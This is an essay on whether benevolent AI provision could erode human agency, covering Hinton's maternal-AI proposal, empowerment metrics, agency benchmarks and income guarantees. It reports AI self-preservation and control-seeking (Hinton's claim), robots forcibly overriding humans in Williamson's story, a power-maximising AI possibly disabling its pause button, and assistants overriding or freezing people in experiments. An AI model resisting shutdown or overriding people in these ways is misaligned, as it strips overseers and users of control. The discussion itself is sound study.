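One objection is that if losing agency is bad for people, an AI that cared about them and understood them would not cause the loss. This threatens the whole argument, because the fifth premise holds that people lose something important even if they stay comfortable. That premise, if true, gives a caring provider a reason to prevent the loss, and if it is false, the loss doesn't matter. On this view, a provider that leaves people seriously worse off must have cared or understood too little, and the remedy is better care.

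Rousse gives this view some support. Drawing on the psychologist Alison Gopnik, Rousse says a good caregiver supports the other person's growing ability to act for herself instead of aiming for a fixed result. According to Rousse, Brian Christian sees enfeeblement as a possible effect of distorted care, much like spoiling a child.

The objection that a benevolent AI would see the harm and avoid it is right about a perfect carer, but only because perfect care is defined to include valuing people's agency and knowing how to protect it. That tells us little about any AI that people might build. Someone who feeds bears can sincerely want to protect them and still get them killed. Even a perfect carer might decide that a person was better off with less agency and less pain. It also could not make people's work necessary again, though it could share its power with them. The practical questions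 are how real but imperfect care goes wrong and whether more intelligence would correct it.

### Hinton's maternal AI

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks people's safety may depend on AI caring about them. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that any smart AI agent will try to stay alive and gain more control, so people cannot count on dominating one that is much more intelligent than they are (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He therefore wants developers to give AI "maternal instincts". He expects that most AIs with this instinct would not want to remove it, because they would not want people to die.

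Hinton repeated the proposal at a conference in Toronto, where he said that only caring AIs could protect people from rogue ones, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*. He presented it again in October 2026 at the Starmus festival in Tenerife, as Magdaleno (2026) reports in *KI als Mutter*. Hinton wants AI to do more than keep people comfortable. One of his slides in Toronto said that a maternal AI would want people to be happy and "to realize their full but rather limited potential".

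He doesn't claim to know how to build one. When a senator asked him about maternal instincts in AI, he answered, "We don't even know if it is possible" (Canadian Senate transcript, Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology, *Evidence*, 2026). He wants governments to fund much more research on the question.

Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, calls the proposal sexist because it treats care and self-sacrifice as naturally female. Hinton could answer much of this criticism by talking about parents instead of mothers. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, asks whether a maternal instinct exists at all. The proposal does not have to depend on one, since many parents do put their children first, whatever the cause.

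Boran also reports the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that human maternal care depends on body chemistry and brain mechanisms that computers lack. An AI might behave caringly without them, but Boran is right that simulated care doesn't guarantee what the AI will do when its incentives change. WORLD's *AI is not your mom* raises a related doubt by arguing that people have to choose selflessness again and again.

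Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, wants "human-centred AI" that preserves dignity and agency. She and Hinton disagree partly about who should be in charge. Hinton prefers AI mothers to AI assistants because, as Boran quotes him, "you can't fire your mother", but anyone worried about domination has reason to prefer an assistant that people can fire.

### Caring for people who never catch up

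Good parents prepare their children to leave. A father who cooks well still lets his daughter burn a few dinners, because one day she will live without him. An AI that expected to stay forever, and to remain better than people at everything, would lack this reason to hold back, and letting people make mistakes to learn skills they would never need would look like a waste.

Parents also get corrected. They remember being children, relatives and teachers may tell them they are overprotective, and their grown children can argue with them as equals. An AI would have no childhood like ours to remember, and people might never be able to judge its care as equals.

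But a carer can support someone's agency without expecting her to become independent. The parents of a woman with a severe learning disability may know that she will always need help, and still encourage her to choose her own flatmates, keep a job and manage some of her money because they think it is good for her to run part of her own life. Permanent inequality between people and AI therefore doesn't rule out Hinton's proposal, but the AI would have to value people's agency for its own sake, or keep them capable in case the AI failed.

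Whether an AI valued agency would depend on how developers trained it. Rousse reports that Christian compares training an AI to raising a child who will later become more capable than its parents and look after them. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) tries a very simple version of this upbringing. In a small simulated world, a "child" neural network can earn rewards by doing its own task or stop to bring water to thirsty people. A "mother" network evaluates the child's proposed actions and blocks harmful ones, and the child learns to reproduce the mother's judgements. After the mother is removed, the child can choose only among actions that its learned measure of care rates as acceptable, however large the reward for its own task.

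In an experiment that also tested harmful speech, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. But this result depended on a rule the networks could not override, and Balogh has no general proof that they would keep the rule if they could remove it. Hinton's claim that a caring AI would want to stay caring therefore remains untested.

### Comfort is easier to measure

Balogh's simulation also shows how a provider could care reliably about the wrong thing. It counts poisoned water and late water as harms, but cannot represent a person forgetting how to fetch her own. A network that brought her clean water on time for the rest of her life would get a perfect score. Balogh was testing only whether care lasts, but any AI trained to care needs some measure of how people are doing.

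Comfort is easy to measure because people thank the provider, give it high ratings and come back. Agency is harder to measure because it partly concerns what someone could do in circumstances that haven't arisen. For example, an assistant that plans a man's week would have to stop for a while to find out whether he can still plan it himself, and this might reasonably annoy him.

Teslo (2026) argues in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* that modern societies have become good at valuing health and comfort but are unsure how to talk about dignity and purpose. Teslo cites a poll in which Americans overwhelmingly preferred creating well-paid jobs to providing income support as a response to AI. This suggests that people want more from work than money, although some may doubt that the government would keep paying.

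A capable AI could probably measure agency well if it tried. Researchers already test people's skills by taking away their AI tools. The AI would then have to give the results enough weight to accept lower ratings from users who wanted more help.

### Why people keep filling the feeder

People who feed wildlife often care about the animals, but they know much more about their own pleasure than about how the animals fare. *Human–nature interactions and the consequences and drivers of provisioning wildlife* (Cox and Gaston, 2018) reviews why people do it. About 12.6 million households in the United Kingdom, or 48%, put out food for birds. Watching the birds makes people feel relaxed and connected to nature, which may encourage them to put out more food.

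The harm is harder for the people feeding the birds to see. Disease spread at feeders probably contributed to a steep decline in British greenfinches, but a householder may never find a sick bird or connect it with her feeder. In New Zealand, where people mostly put out bread, feeding helps introduced species at the expense of native ones, but a garden full of introduced sparrows still looks like a success. Cox and Gaston suggest there may be a "missing feedback loop", in which people do not experience the harm and so do not associate it with feeding birds.

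The concern may still be real. Many people feed birds to help them through harsh winters, when short days leave less time for watching birds. People who feed birds regularly also said they would put out food even if there were no birds in the garden. Cox and Gaston interpret this as anticipation of future pleasure, but it could also be concern for the birds. Either motive can keep someone filling the feeder without checking whether it helps the birds.

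An AI could make the same mistake without enjoying anything. If its developers train it on users' approval, it can learn to judge what is good for them by what they approve of, much as the householder judges the birds' health by the pleasure of feeding them. Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations that might have disempowered them. Human providers may be even more like the householder, since an official who hands out a popular income gets thanked long before anyone knows how it affects the recipients.

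### When small favours add up

Even a provider that measures agency correctly may miss the harm if it judges each act of help separately. Suppose an AI can take over any of 50 everyday tasks for a woman called Marta, and each one is worth 10 units of wellbeing to her. Losing practice at one task costs her little, because she can work around it using her other skills. The more skills she loses, the harder this becomes. If giving up n tasks costs her n²/4 units in total, her net gain is

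10n − n²/4

| Tasks the AI takes over (invented example) | Benefit | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.25 | 9.75 |
| 20 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 50 | 500 | 625 | −125 |

An AI that treats every request as if it were the first expects to do 9.75 units of good each time. After 50 requests, it will have left Marta 125 units worse off than if it had never helped, though she was glad of the help every time. It should have stopped after 20 tasks, because the 20th does her 9.75 units of harm, which is less than its benefit, while the 21st does 10.25, which is more.

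More knowledge solves this problem. An AI that kept track of the tasks it had taken over could warn Marta when the total reached 20, so the objection from true benevolence holds in her case.

The problem is harder when the harm falls on other people. Suppose a town's 1,000 residents all know how to run the waterworks by hand. Anyone who stops practising saves 10 units of effort but makes the town slightly less able to cope with a failure, so each resident loses 0.02 units. The person who stops is 9.98 units better off. If everyone stops, each resident saves 10 units but loses 20.

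If each resident has a separate assistant that cares only about that resident, every assistant should advise its user to stop practising. An assistant that insisted on practice would leave its user 9.98 units worse off and hardly help the town. A single AI that cared about all the residents could consider the total effect on them and might pay some of them to keep practising. Separate assistants, however kind and intelligent, would need some kind of agreement to keep residents practising.

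*When Autonomy Breaks* describes a similar process for decisions, and assumes that the AI always acts in humanity's best interests. It compares the result to a conservatorship, a legal arrangement in which a guardian manages the affairs of someone who cannot. As the AI's judgement improves, people get worse results by deciding for themselves than by letting it decide, so handing over each decision looks sensible. Eventually they must choose between running their own lives badly and letting the AI run them well.

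### When people's wishes adapt

A provider that asks people whether they mind could still miss the harm, because people can adjust their wishes to fit a narrowed set of options. Philosophers call the resulting wishes adaptive preferences. The social theorist Jon Elster examined them in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour.

The economist Amartya Sen cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Anyone who relied on these answers would have sent doctors to the men, although widows were generally among the most deprived people in the region. Sen thought the widows had learned not to expect much.

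People provided for by a kind AI would be far better off than those widows, and they might have more options in most areas of life. But they could lose the chance to do work that others needed, and gradually stop wanting to do it. If the AI then asked whether they missed such work, they could honestly say no.

Observers can also mistake misery for contentment when people have not adapted. According to *When Autonomy Breaks*, Northerners often remarked how happy enslaved people in the American South looked as they worked and sang in the fields. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery, wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy.

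A preference that has adapted to someone's circumstances can still deserve respect. Someone who goes blind may come to love music more than she ever loved painting, and nobody should tell her she is mistaken about her own life. A preference deserves more trust if people keep it when they know about the alternatives and could choose them. The first generation to live on AI's output could compare that life with their earlier one. Their grandchildren would know the old life only from descriptions, and might find it unappealing.

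### When people choose the more helpful provider

Suppose one company's assistant writes a student's essay on request, and another company's makes the student try first. Many students will choose the assistant that writes the essay, at least the night before a deadline. If 10% of the second company's remaining users left each year and nobody replaced them, the company would have about 35% of its original users after ten years. Its managers might care about learning and still decide to drop the restriction.

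Hinton doubts that companies will look far enough ahead to resist this pressure. In *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026), he says that for the companies' owners, short-term profits drive the research. Governments could face similar pressure, because a party that promises more free services may beat one that asks people to keep practising for emergencies.

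But people sometimes pay to have things made difficult for them. They join gyms, hire strict music teachers and send their children to demanding schools. A market for restrained assistants could exist, especially where users can see themselves improving. An AI with no rivals would also face less competitive pressure, though earlier competition might already have shaped its values.

### Two tests of what people lose

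Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands" imagines robots whose purpose is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They arrive in a small American town and offer their services free to people who sign over their property. Then they forbid anything dangerous, including driving and using sharp tools. When their inventor tries to stop them, they operate on his brain and make him content. Underhill, the main character, is left with nothing to do but sit with his hands folded, and he insists that he is perfectly happy so that they won't operate on him too.

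The humanoids don't want to hurt anyone, but their idea of harm is too narrow, and their inventor made sure that no human could change it because he feared people would misuse them. The story is a good warning against building an incomplete idea of welfare into a machine that nobody can correct. It is a weaker test of benevolent provisioning, because the humanoids use force. If they had let Underhill drive and use his tools whenever he liked, he would have kept most of what he loses in the story. He might still have wondered why he should bother making a table when a humanoid could make a better one in minutes.

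Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) helps separate that worry from the loss of freedom. Nozick imagines an experience machine that could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. He thinks most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do these things and not just have the experience of doing them.

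An AI provider could supply real houses, medicines and friends without deceiving anyone, so Nozick's experience machine is not a close parallel. He then adds a "result machine", which brings about in the real world whatever result you would have produced yourself, such as a novel or a cure for a disease. People who still object must care about doing at least some things themselves, because the results are real and as good as their own would have been. They could lose the chance to do those things even if the provider is honest, competent and uses no force.

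Such intuitions may come partly from habit. In experiments published in 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's question by asking students to imagine learning that they already lived in an experience machine. When he told them nothing about their real lives, about half said they would stay. People who had always lived with a result machine might also want to keep it. That could be another adaptive preference, but it could equally mean that people today dislike the machine mainly because they aren't used to it.

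### The case for accepting the help

A life without necessary work could still be very good. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what people would do in a "solved world", where technology can meet nearly every need. Machines would take people's jobs, and much of what people now do in their free time would also lose its practical point. A pill might keep you as fit as daily exercise would, and a robot might look after your children better than you could.

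Bostrom thinks much of value would remain. People could feel great pleasure, have richer experiences and do things for their own sake. They could also set themselves goals that require their own effort, as a golfer does by agreeing not to carry the ball to the hole. Some purposes would survive without artificial rules, because a machine cannot keep a promise you made to your brother or take your place in a family tradition. It is somewhat encouraging that people still play chess seriously decades after computers began beating the best players.

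This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks people need to be useful to live well. Hinton is less optimistic, at least about the near future. He told the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology that a basic income would help, but would not restore the dignity of unemployed people who felt they had lost their purpose. Those people, however, would be living in a society that still admired work, unlike Bostrom's utopians. Bostrom's reply also depends on the supply being secure. People whose provider might fail or change its mind would have good reason to keep some practical skills.

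*If you’re not supposed to end up as a pet of the AI*, an online comment, goes further, arguing that living as an AI's pet need not conflict with human values. Most people grew up under the care of powerful parents, and many remember it fondly. Many people today do not live by their own strength, and their lives still have value. The comment also argues that evolution probably did not give people a deep aversion to following someone more powerful, since rebelling against a ruler like Genghis Khan usually made a person less likely to leave descendants.

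These points make it plausible that a pet's life could be worth living. But the comment assumes that nobody knows how to build an AI that cares about people more than an owner cares about a pet, and it mostly compares being a pet with being dead. According to the comment, a treaty to stop superintelligence development might be the right choice if it gave people time to build something better. Being a happy pet is better than being dead, but that is no reason to prefer it to a life with both comfort and agency.

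Withholding help can also be disrespectful. A woman with arthritis who asks an AI to write her letters does not want to hear that writing them herself would be good for her. She can go elsewhere if there are other AIs, but if this one is the only provider, its refusal takes an option away from her for her own good, which is very close to the paternalism the humanoids practise.

Rousse uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between what people want and what they want to want, which offers a partial solution. A man who wants to learn Spanish but keeps using a translation app may be grateful to an assistant that makes him try first, because it serves his own aim. If he has no wish to learn, an AI that respects his agency has to let him keep using the app, even if he never learns any Spanish.

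Even a provider that saw the harm clearly might have to allow some of it. It could warn people, offer lessons and pay them to practise, but if it would not force anyone, it would have to let the last person who could run the waterworks by hand stop practising.

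## Designing AI help that keeps people capable

A provider that won't force anyone to practise can still choose what kind of help to offer. Suppose a landlord unfairly keeps a tenant's deposit. An AI could write her a letter demanding it back, which gives her a result. It could explain tenancy law and let her write the letter, which teaches her a skill. Or it could tell her about a free tribunal she had never heard of and let her decide whether to use it, which gives her another option.

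Giving her the result makes sense if the job is urgent or rare, or if she doesn't want to learn it. Teaching makes sense if she is likely to need the skill when the AI isn't available. Suppose the lesson takes three hours, she will need 40 such letters in her life, and the AI will be unavailable for 1% of them. If each of those would take her five hours longer without the lesson, the lesson saves her two hours on average, which is less time than it takes. First aid is still worth learning, because someone who is choking can't wait while a bystander asks an AI what to do. Widening her options helps most when the AI doesn't know what she wants. For example, she may care more about staying on good terms with the landlord than about the money.

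### Empowerment as a number

Researchers have turned the idea of widening someone's options into a quantity that an AI can maximise. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined "empowerment" as the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about a later state of the world. For a person in situation s, it is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

A is the person's action, S′ is the later state, and I is the mutual information between them, or how much knowing one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose among her actions.

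A woman stands at a crossroads where four roads lead to four different towns. If she picks a road at random, anyone who learns which town she reached can tell which road she took. Identifying one of four roads takes two yes-or-no questions, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the roads led to the same town, she could reach only three towns, and her empowerment would be log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

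A man who receives everything he could want, but whose actions make no difference to what happens next, has only one possible outcome. His score is log₂ 1 = 0 bits, the lowest possible, however comfortable he is. This is why the measure looks promising to anyone worried about benevolent provisioning.

### Assistants that try to increase it

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) appears to be the first paper to use this idea to help real people. Assistants usually try to work out a person's goal and then help her reach it, which can go badly if they guess wrong. In the paper's example, a robot controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person, and doors C and D lead to the same place. A robot that guessed her goal might open B when she wanted C, while one that increased her empowerment would open both B and C without guessing.

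They tested this in a simulation where a person was surrounded by four heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. The step counts in the table are averages over the trials in which the person reached the goal.

| Assistant's method | Person reached the goal | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Guess from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
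| Guess from every space on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increase empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistant that guessed the person's goal failed when it put a block on top of the real goal. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further clue. Guessing is still better when the possible goals are few and known, because it is faster.

Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player tries to land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot shared the controls but could not see the flags. People landed successfully in 33% of games when the copilot's reward included a rough estimate of their empowerment, and in 17% when it did not. The better copilot mostly kept the craft steady. But when the reward gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because landing would have limited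 where the craft could go next.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) estimates empowerment in more complicated settings by measuring how much a person's actions matter given how she actually behaves, instead of finding the maximum over everything she might do. In Overcooked, a cooking game, an assistant using this method passed ingredients to a simulated cook and outscored three alternatives in all three kitchens. In the most cramped kitchen it scored 91, compared with 69 for an assistant that moved at random, 39 for one that inferred the cook's aims, and 5 for Du's method. The last two were weak baselines there, since both scored below random movement. The assistant was not tested with real people.

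*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. When her next few words are easy to predict, typing them herself gives her little influence over the finished program, so the assistant can type them for her. It should stop when she reaches a real decision. To train this behavior, the researchers used a language model to estimate how likely each stretch of existing code was, and trained the assistant only on stretches whose likelihood passed a threshold.

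Eighteen programmers tried the empowering assistant and an ordinary one limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which, and 78% said they would rather use the empowering one. It made about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333, and its suggestions were about half as long. The programmers accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2% of the ordinary assistant's. People can therefore prefer a more restrained assistant, at least if they already know how to program.

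The study did not test whether either assistant affected what the programmers could do alone. Predictable code is also what a beginner most needs to practise. If an assistant writes every simple loop for her, she still makes the important decisions, but she may never learn enough to make them well.

### When empowering one person restricts another

A manager's scheduling assistant might book all the best meeting rooms and leave her colleagues with nowhere to meet. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this problem in small simulated grids containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. They generated 100 layouts for each type of assistant. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

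| What the assistant can do | When it maximises the user's empowerment | When it infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander so often because her movements interfered with the goal it had inferred for the user. The empowering assistant already modeled her movements as random, so it had less reason to freeze her.

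Some of these cases look more like neglect than harm. In one layout, the bystander starts stuck in a corner, and the assistant leaves her there because freeing her wouldn't help the user. She counts as disempowered because an assistant moving boxes at random would probably have freed her.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant equally for the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the bystander had lost empowerment, this change raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, and there is no obvious way to decide how much each person should count.

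Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an answer to that question. They measure a person's power by the goals she could reach:

W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

V(g) is a person's chance of reaching goal g if she tries. If she can choose between two certain outcomes, W is 1 bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, there are four possible outcomes, and she has a one-half chance of reaching whichever one she tries for. The squares of these chances add up to 4 × ¼ = 1, so W is 0 bits. An AI that maximised W would therefore try to give people reliable options.

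For a group, the AI tries to minimize the sum of its members' 2^(−W). Two people with one bit each contribute ½ + ½ = 1. If the AI took away one person's last choice, her contribution would rise to 1, and the total would stay above 1 however much power the other person gained. The AI could therefore never justify taking someone's last choice by giving more to a person who already had one, though it could still take a few options from someone who had many.

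Heitzig and Potham tested their approach in a simulation with one robot, one person and a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The experiment could not test the protection for groups because it included only one person.

### What the number leaves out

Empowerment measures how many options people have, regardless of whether they value them. Choosing among 16 kinds of jam scores four bits, while choosing whether to marry someone scores one. A provider could therefore raise people's scores by giving them more products to choose from while taking away their vote.

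The measure also penalizes choices that commit people to something. Myers and colleagues point out that a couple with a child has fewer places to go on holiday, but nobody wants an AI to stop them from having children.

For people who depend on a provider, the most serious gap is that the calculation normally assumes the AI will keep working. Suppose Tomas can reach 16 different outcomes with a powerful assistant, but only two if it fails, because he has lost his skills. With a more modest assistant, he can reach eight whether or not it works. Tomas has four bits of empowerment with the powerful assistant and three with the modest one, so an AI that maximised his empowerment would choose to be the powerful one and let his skills lapse.

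Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume a small chance that it will start behaving randomly, or even working against people. In Tomas's case, a few short outages would not change the choice. If the powerful assistant is down for a fraction q of the time, his average is 4 − 3q bits, which stays above three until q reaches one third. A small yearly chance of permanent failure could change the choice, but only if the AI looked far enough ahead.

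An AI that maximises people's power might also be hard to turn off. Heitzig and Potham expect it usually to keep a working pause button, but say it might disable the button if it estimated that pausing it would greatly reduce people's power. That is a good reason to guarantee people's control over the AI separately instead of expecting it to follow from the objective.

### How assistants behave now

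*HumanAgencyBench* takes a more direct approach and checks how chatbots respond in situations where a user's agency is at stake. It has 500 test messages for each of six behaviours, and another AI marks the replies. These are the average scores of 25 models:

| What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Respects an odd but harmless value, such as a love of palindromes | 42.1% |
| Corrects a false statement in the user's message | 39.6% |
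| Leaves a major life decision to a user who asks the AI to make it | 39.2% |
| Guides a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Declines to act as the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Asks for missing information before answering | 24.2% |

Some of these judgements are debatable. An experienced user may prefer a quick guess to a clarifying question, and an adult may have good reasons for wanting an AI companion. The low score for guiding students is harder to excuse. The students in those tests had asked for help without the answer, so withholding it would not have been paternalistic, but the typical reply explained the method and then gave the answer.

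Newer models scored higher on some tests and lower on others. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on turning down close relationships, but Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. On asking for missing information, four of the newest models scored between 62% and 81%, while 12 older ones scored below 10%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't describe the assistants people use now. Each test is also a single message, whereas reliance usually builds over many conversations.

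Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, examined when AI tutors interrupt students. A tutor read a simulated student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once. Across 1,500 problems in mathematics, coding and brain teasers, four AI models interrupted in 90% of cases, after seeing an average of 18% of the student's reasoning. When they interrupted, their help corrected the student's answer about a quarter of the time and made a correct answer wrong about 5% of the time. It did not reliably help the student solve a related problem afterwards.

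Teo and colleagues also gave 30 of the brain teasers to human tutors. The humans stepped in 74% of the time, compared with 94% for the AI models. They waited until they had seen about three-quarters of the reasoning, while the AI models stepped in after about one quarter. The humans revealed the full solution in 5% of their messages, compared with 14% for the AI models.

When the AI tutors could see a student's full reasoning and whether the answer was right, they interrupted fewer than 3% of the students who were going to succeed. Much of the excess help therefore seems to come from tutors stepping in before they find out whether the student needs it. Asking the tutors to intervene only if truly necessary did not change the overall pattern. The students were simulated by a language model, so the experiment is better evidence of how AI tutors behave than of how much people learn from them.

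### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and the company uses it in training. The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, so Claude can simply write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for them. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

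Under this test, Claude can respond differently to a student and a busy accountant who ask for the same thing. But Claude has to guess what each of them would think on reflection, often from a few lines of text. People's considered views may also have adapted to life with AI. Because the test applies to one person at a time, it would not protect a town where each person sensibly stops practising how to run the waterworks by hand.

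OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, puts more weight on what users ask for. Its *Model Spec* (2025) describes the assistant as a tool for empowering users and developers, and aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it wants its models to follow a chain of command that includes instructions from the company, developers and users, and that this reflects the value it places on human autonomy. It does not want them to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative.

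OpenAI's approach protects people better against an AI with a mistaken idea of what is good for them, while Anthropic's test does more for someone whose own requests are gradually weakening a skill she wants to keep. The two companies are closer on emotional dependence. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to discourage exclusive attachment to it, using clinicians' advice on what counts as unhealthy.

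Neither company's rules guarantee how its models will behave. *HumanAgencyBench* found that Anthropic's models supported agency the most overall but were the worst at respecting users' unusual values. Those models came out before Anthropic's constitution, which, like OpenAI's published principles, describes what the company is aiming for.

### Fading help and practising without AI

A tutor can reduce its help as a student improves. It might begin with a complete solution, then leave out the last step, then give only a hint, and finally say nothing unless the student gets stuck. This takes longer than giving answers, and the benefit may be modest. In the Turkish mathematics experiment, students whose tutor gave hints learned about as much as students who used a textbook.

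People who already have a skill need practice more than lessons. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often in suitable conditions, because constant use of the autopilot could weaken their ability to recover from an emergency. Pilots can fly by hand when the weather is calm and a colleague is watching, so the risk to passengers is low.

If doctors sometimes work without AI to maintain their skills, some patients may be harmed. Suppose doctors find 90% of fractures on their own and 95% with AI, and they work without it on a tenth of their scans. For every 1,000 patients with a fracture, 100 get an unaided reading, and five of those leave with a fracture that the AI would have helped to find. The clinic could avoid this by having doctors record their opinion before seeing the AI's, so that every patient still gets the benefit of both.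 This takes more time, and doctors may look less carefully if they know the AI will check the scan too.

Users can also set limits for themselves. For example, a language learner might tell an assistant to let her try before it helps. She could easily cancel this limit when she is tired, so she might also ask the assistant to wait a day before lifting it. If a company imposed the same delay on everyone, many users would probably switch to a competitor.

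These measures are worth little unless someone checks what people can do without the AI. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes one way to check, in which participants solve a problem with an AI and then a similar one alone. The researchers screened people for basic skill in using AI and controlled the quality of the AI's help so that differences in its accuracy would not distort the results. To test for dependence, such a study would also need a group that never had access to the AI.

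An employer could run a simpler version by asking staff to do one familiar task a month without AI. If their work got worse, the employer could change how they used AI, much as the kākāpō team adjusted the birds' food after checking the chicks. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants check in with users occasionally, and that standard tests could let people compare how different models affect them. Check-ins would take users little effort, but someone who has come to depend on an assistant may not realise it when asked.

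Gradually withdrawing help doesn't suit everyone. A man with severe dyslexia may always need help with letters, and a nurse who asks an AI to check a dose at three in the morning needs the answer immediately. The AI can teach her how to check it after her shift if she wants.

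## Ownership, rights and reserves that limit dependence on a provider

A farmer might learn enough from an AI to run her whole irrigation system herself. But if a company owns the pumps and the water, it can still double the price or cut off her supply. Good teaching protects her skill, but she would also need some control over the supply, which could come from an enforceable contract, a share in the pumps, another company to buy from, or a full tank and a hand pump.

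Each of these protects her against a different loss, and so do the larger versions that a whole country might adopt.

| Safeguard | What it mainly protects | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Entitlements people can enforce | Freedom from the provider's whims | Lawmakers repeal them, or nobody enforces them |
| Ownership of what produces the supply | Income and a say in decisions | The shares lose value, or a few officials control the votes |
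| Several independent providers | Resilience, and bargaining power against any one of them | They share a weak point or act together |
| Reserves, and people who can still do the work | Resilience, and the ability to hold out in a dispute | Stocks run out and skills lapse |

### What an entitlement secures

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that officials must give people on welfare a hearing before stopping their payments. A caseworker who dislikes someone therefore can't stop that person's payments at will, which removes much of what Pettit calls domination.

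An entitlement protects people less well against the lawmakers who wrote it. Ephram Nestor, an immigrant from Bulgaria, had paid Social Security taxes for 19 years when the government deported him in 1956 for having been a Communist in the 1930s. A law Congress passed in 1954 also took away his pension. The Supreme Court upheld this in 1960, ruling that workers have no property right in their future benefits.

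Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, wants the government to pay people far more than a basic income. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in April 2026 he called for a "universal high income", paid by federal cheque, as "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI". He expects AI and robots to increase the supply of goods faster than the supply of money, so the cheques would not cause inflation. By June he was predicting falling prices and urging the Treasury to "send money directly to the people", according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy*.

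The arithmetic works if his forecast is right. If the money supply grew by 50% while output doubled, average prices should fall by about a quarter. *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* accepts that this is possible but calls the prediction "wishful thinking". Rents could also rise while other prices fell, because robots can't increase the amount of land in city centres.

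Musk's April post gave no amount or source of funding. Sending 340 million Americans $50,000 each a year would cost $17 trillion annually, about half of what the US economy now produces. Payments that large would make people very comfortable. But Congress would have to approve the money and could later refuse it, so it could ignore recipients as easily as before.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more specific about funding. In an essay that shares the title *Policy on the AI Exponential* with his company's proposals, he suggests taxing AI companies or capital gains to support people's incomes if AI permanently lowers demand for their work. He thinks it matters even more that people find purpose and agency, but doubts that policy can do much about this directly, except to buy society time.

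### Alaska's dividend

Alaska's constitution protects the fund that pays for the state's dividend, but not the dividend itself. In 1976 voters amended the constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. Politicians may not spend the principal unless voters amend the constitution again. The legislature created the dividend by ordinary law and can change it the same way.

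Alaska's politicians left the dividend formula alone for decades. In 1999 they asked voters whether the state could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, and more than 80% said no. Then the price of oil fell from over $100 a barrel in 2014 to under $30 in early 2016. Alaska has no state income tax or sales tax, so it had little other revenue. In June 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend. Each person received $1,022 instead of about $2,050, so a family of four lost roughly $4,100 with about three months' notice.

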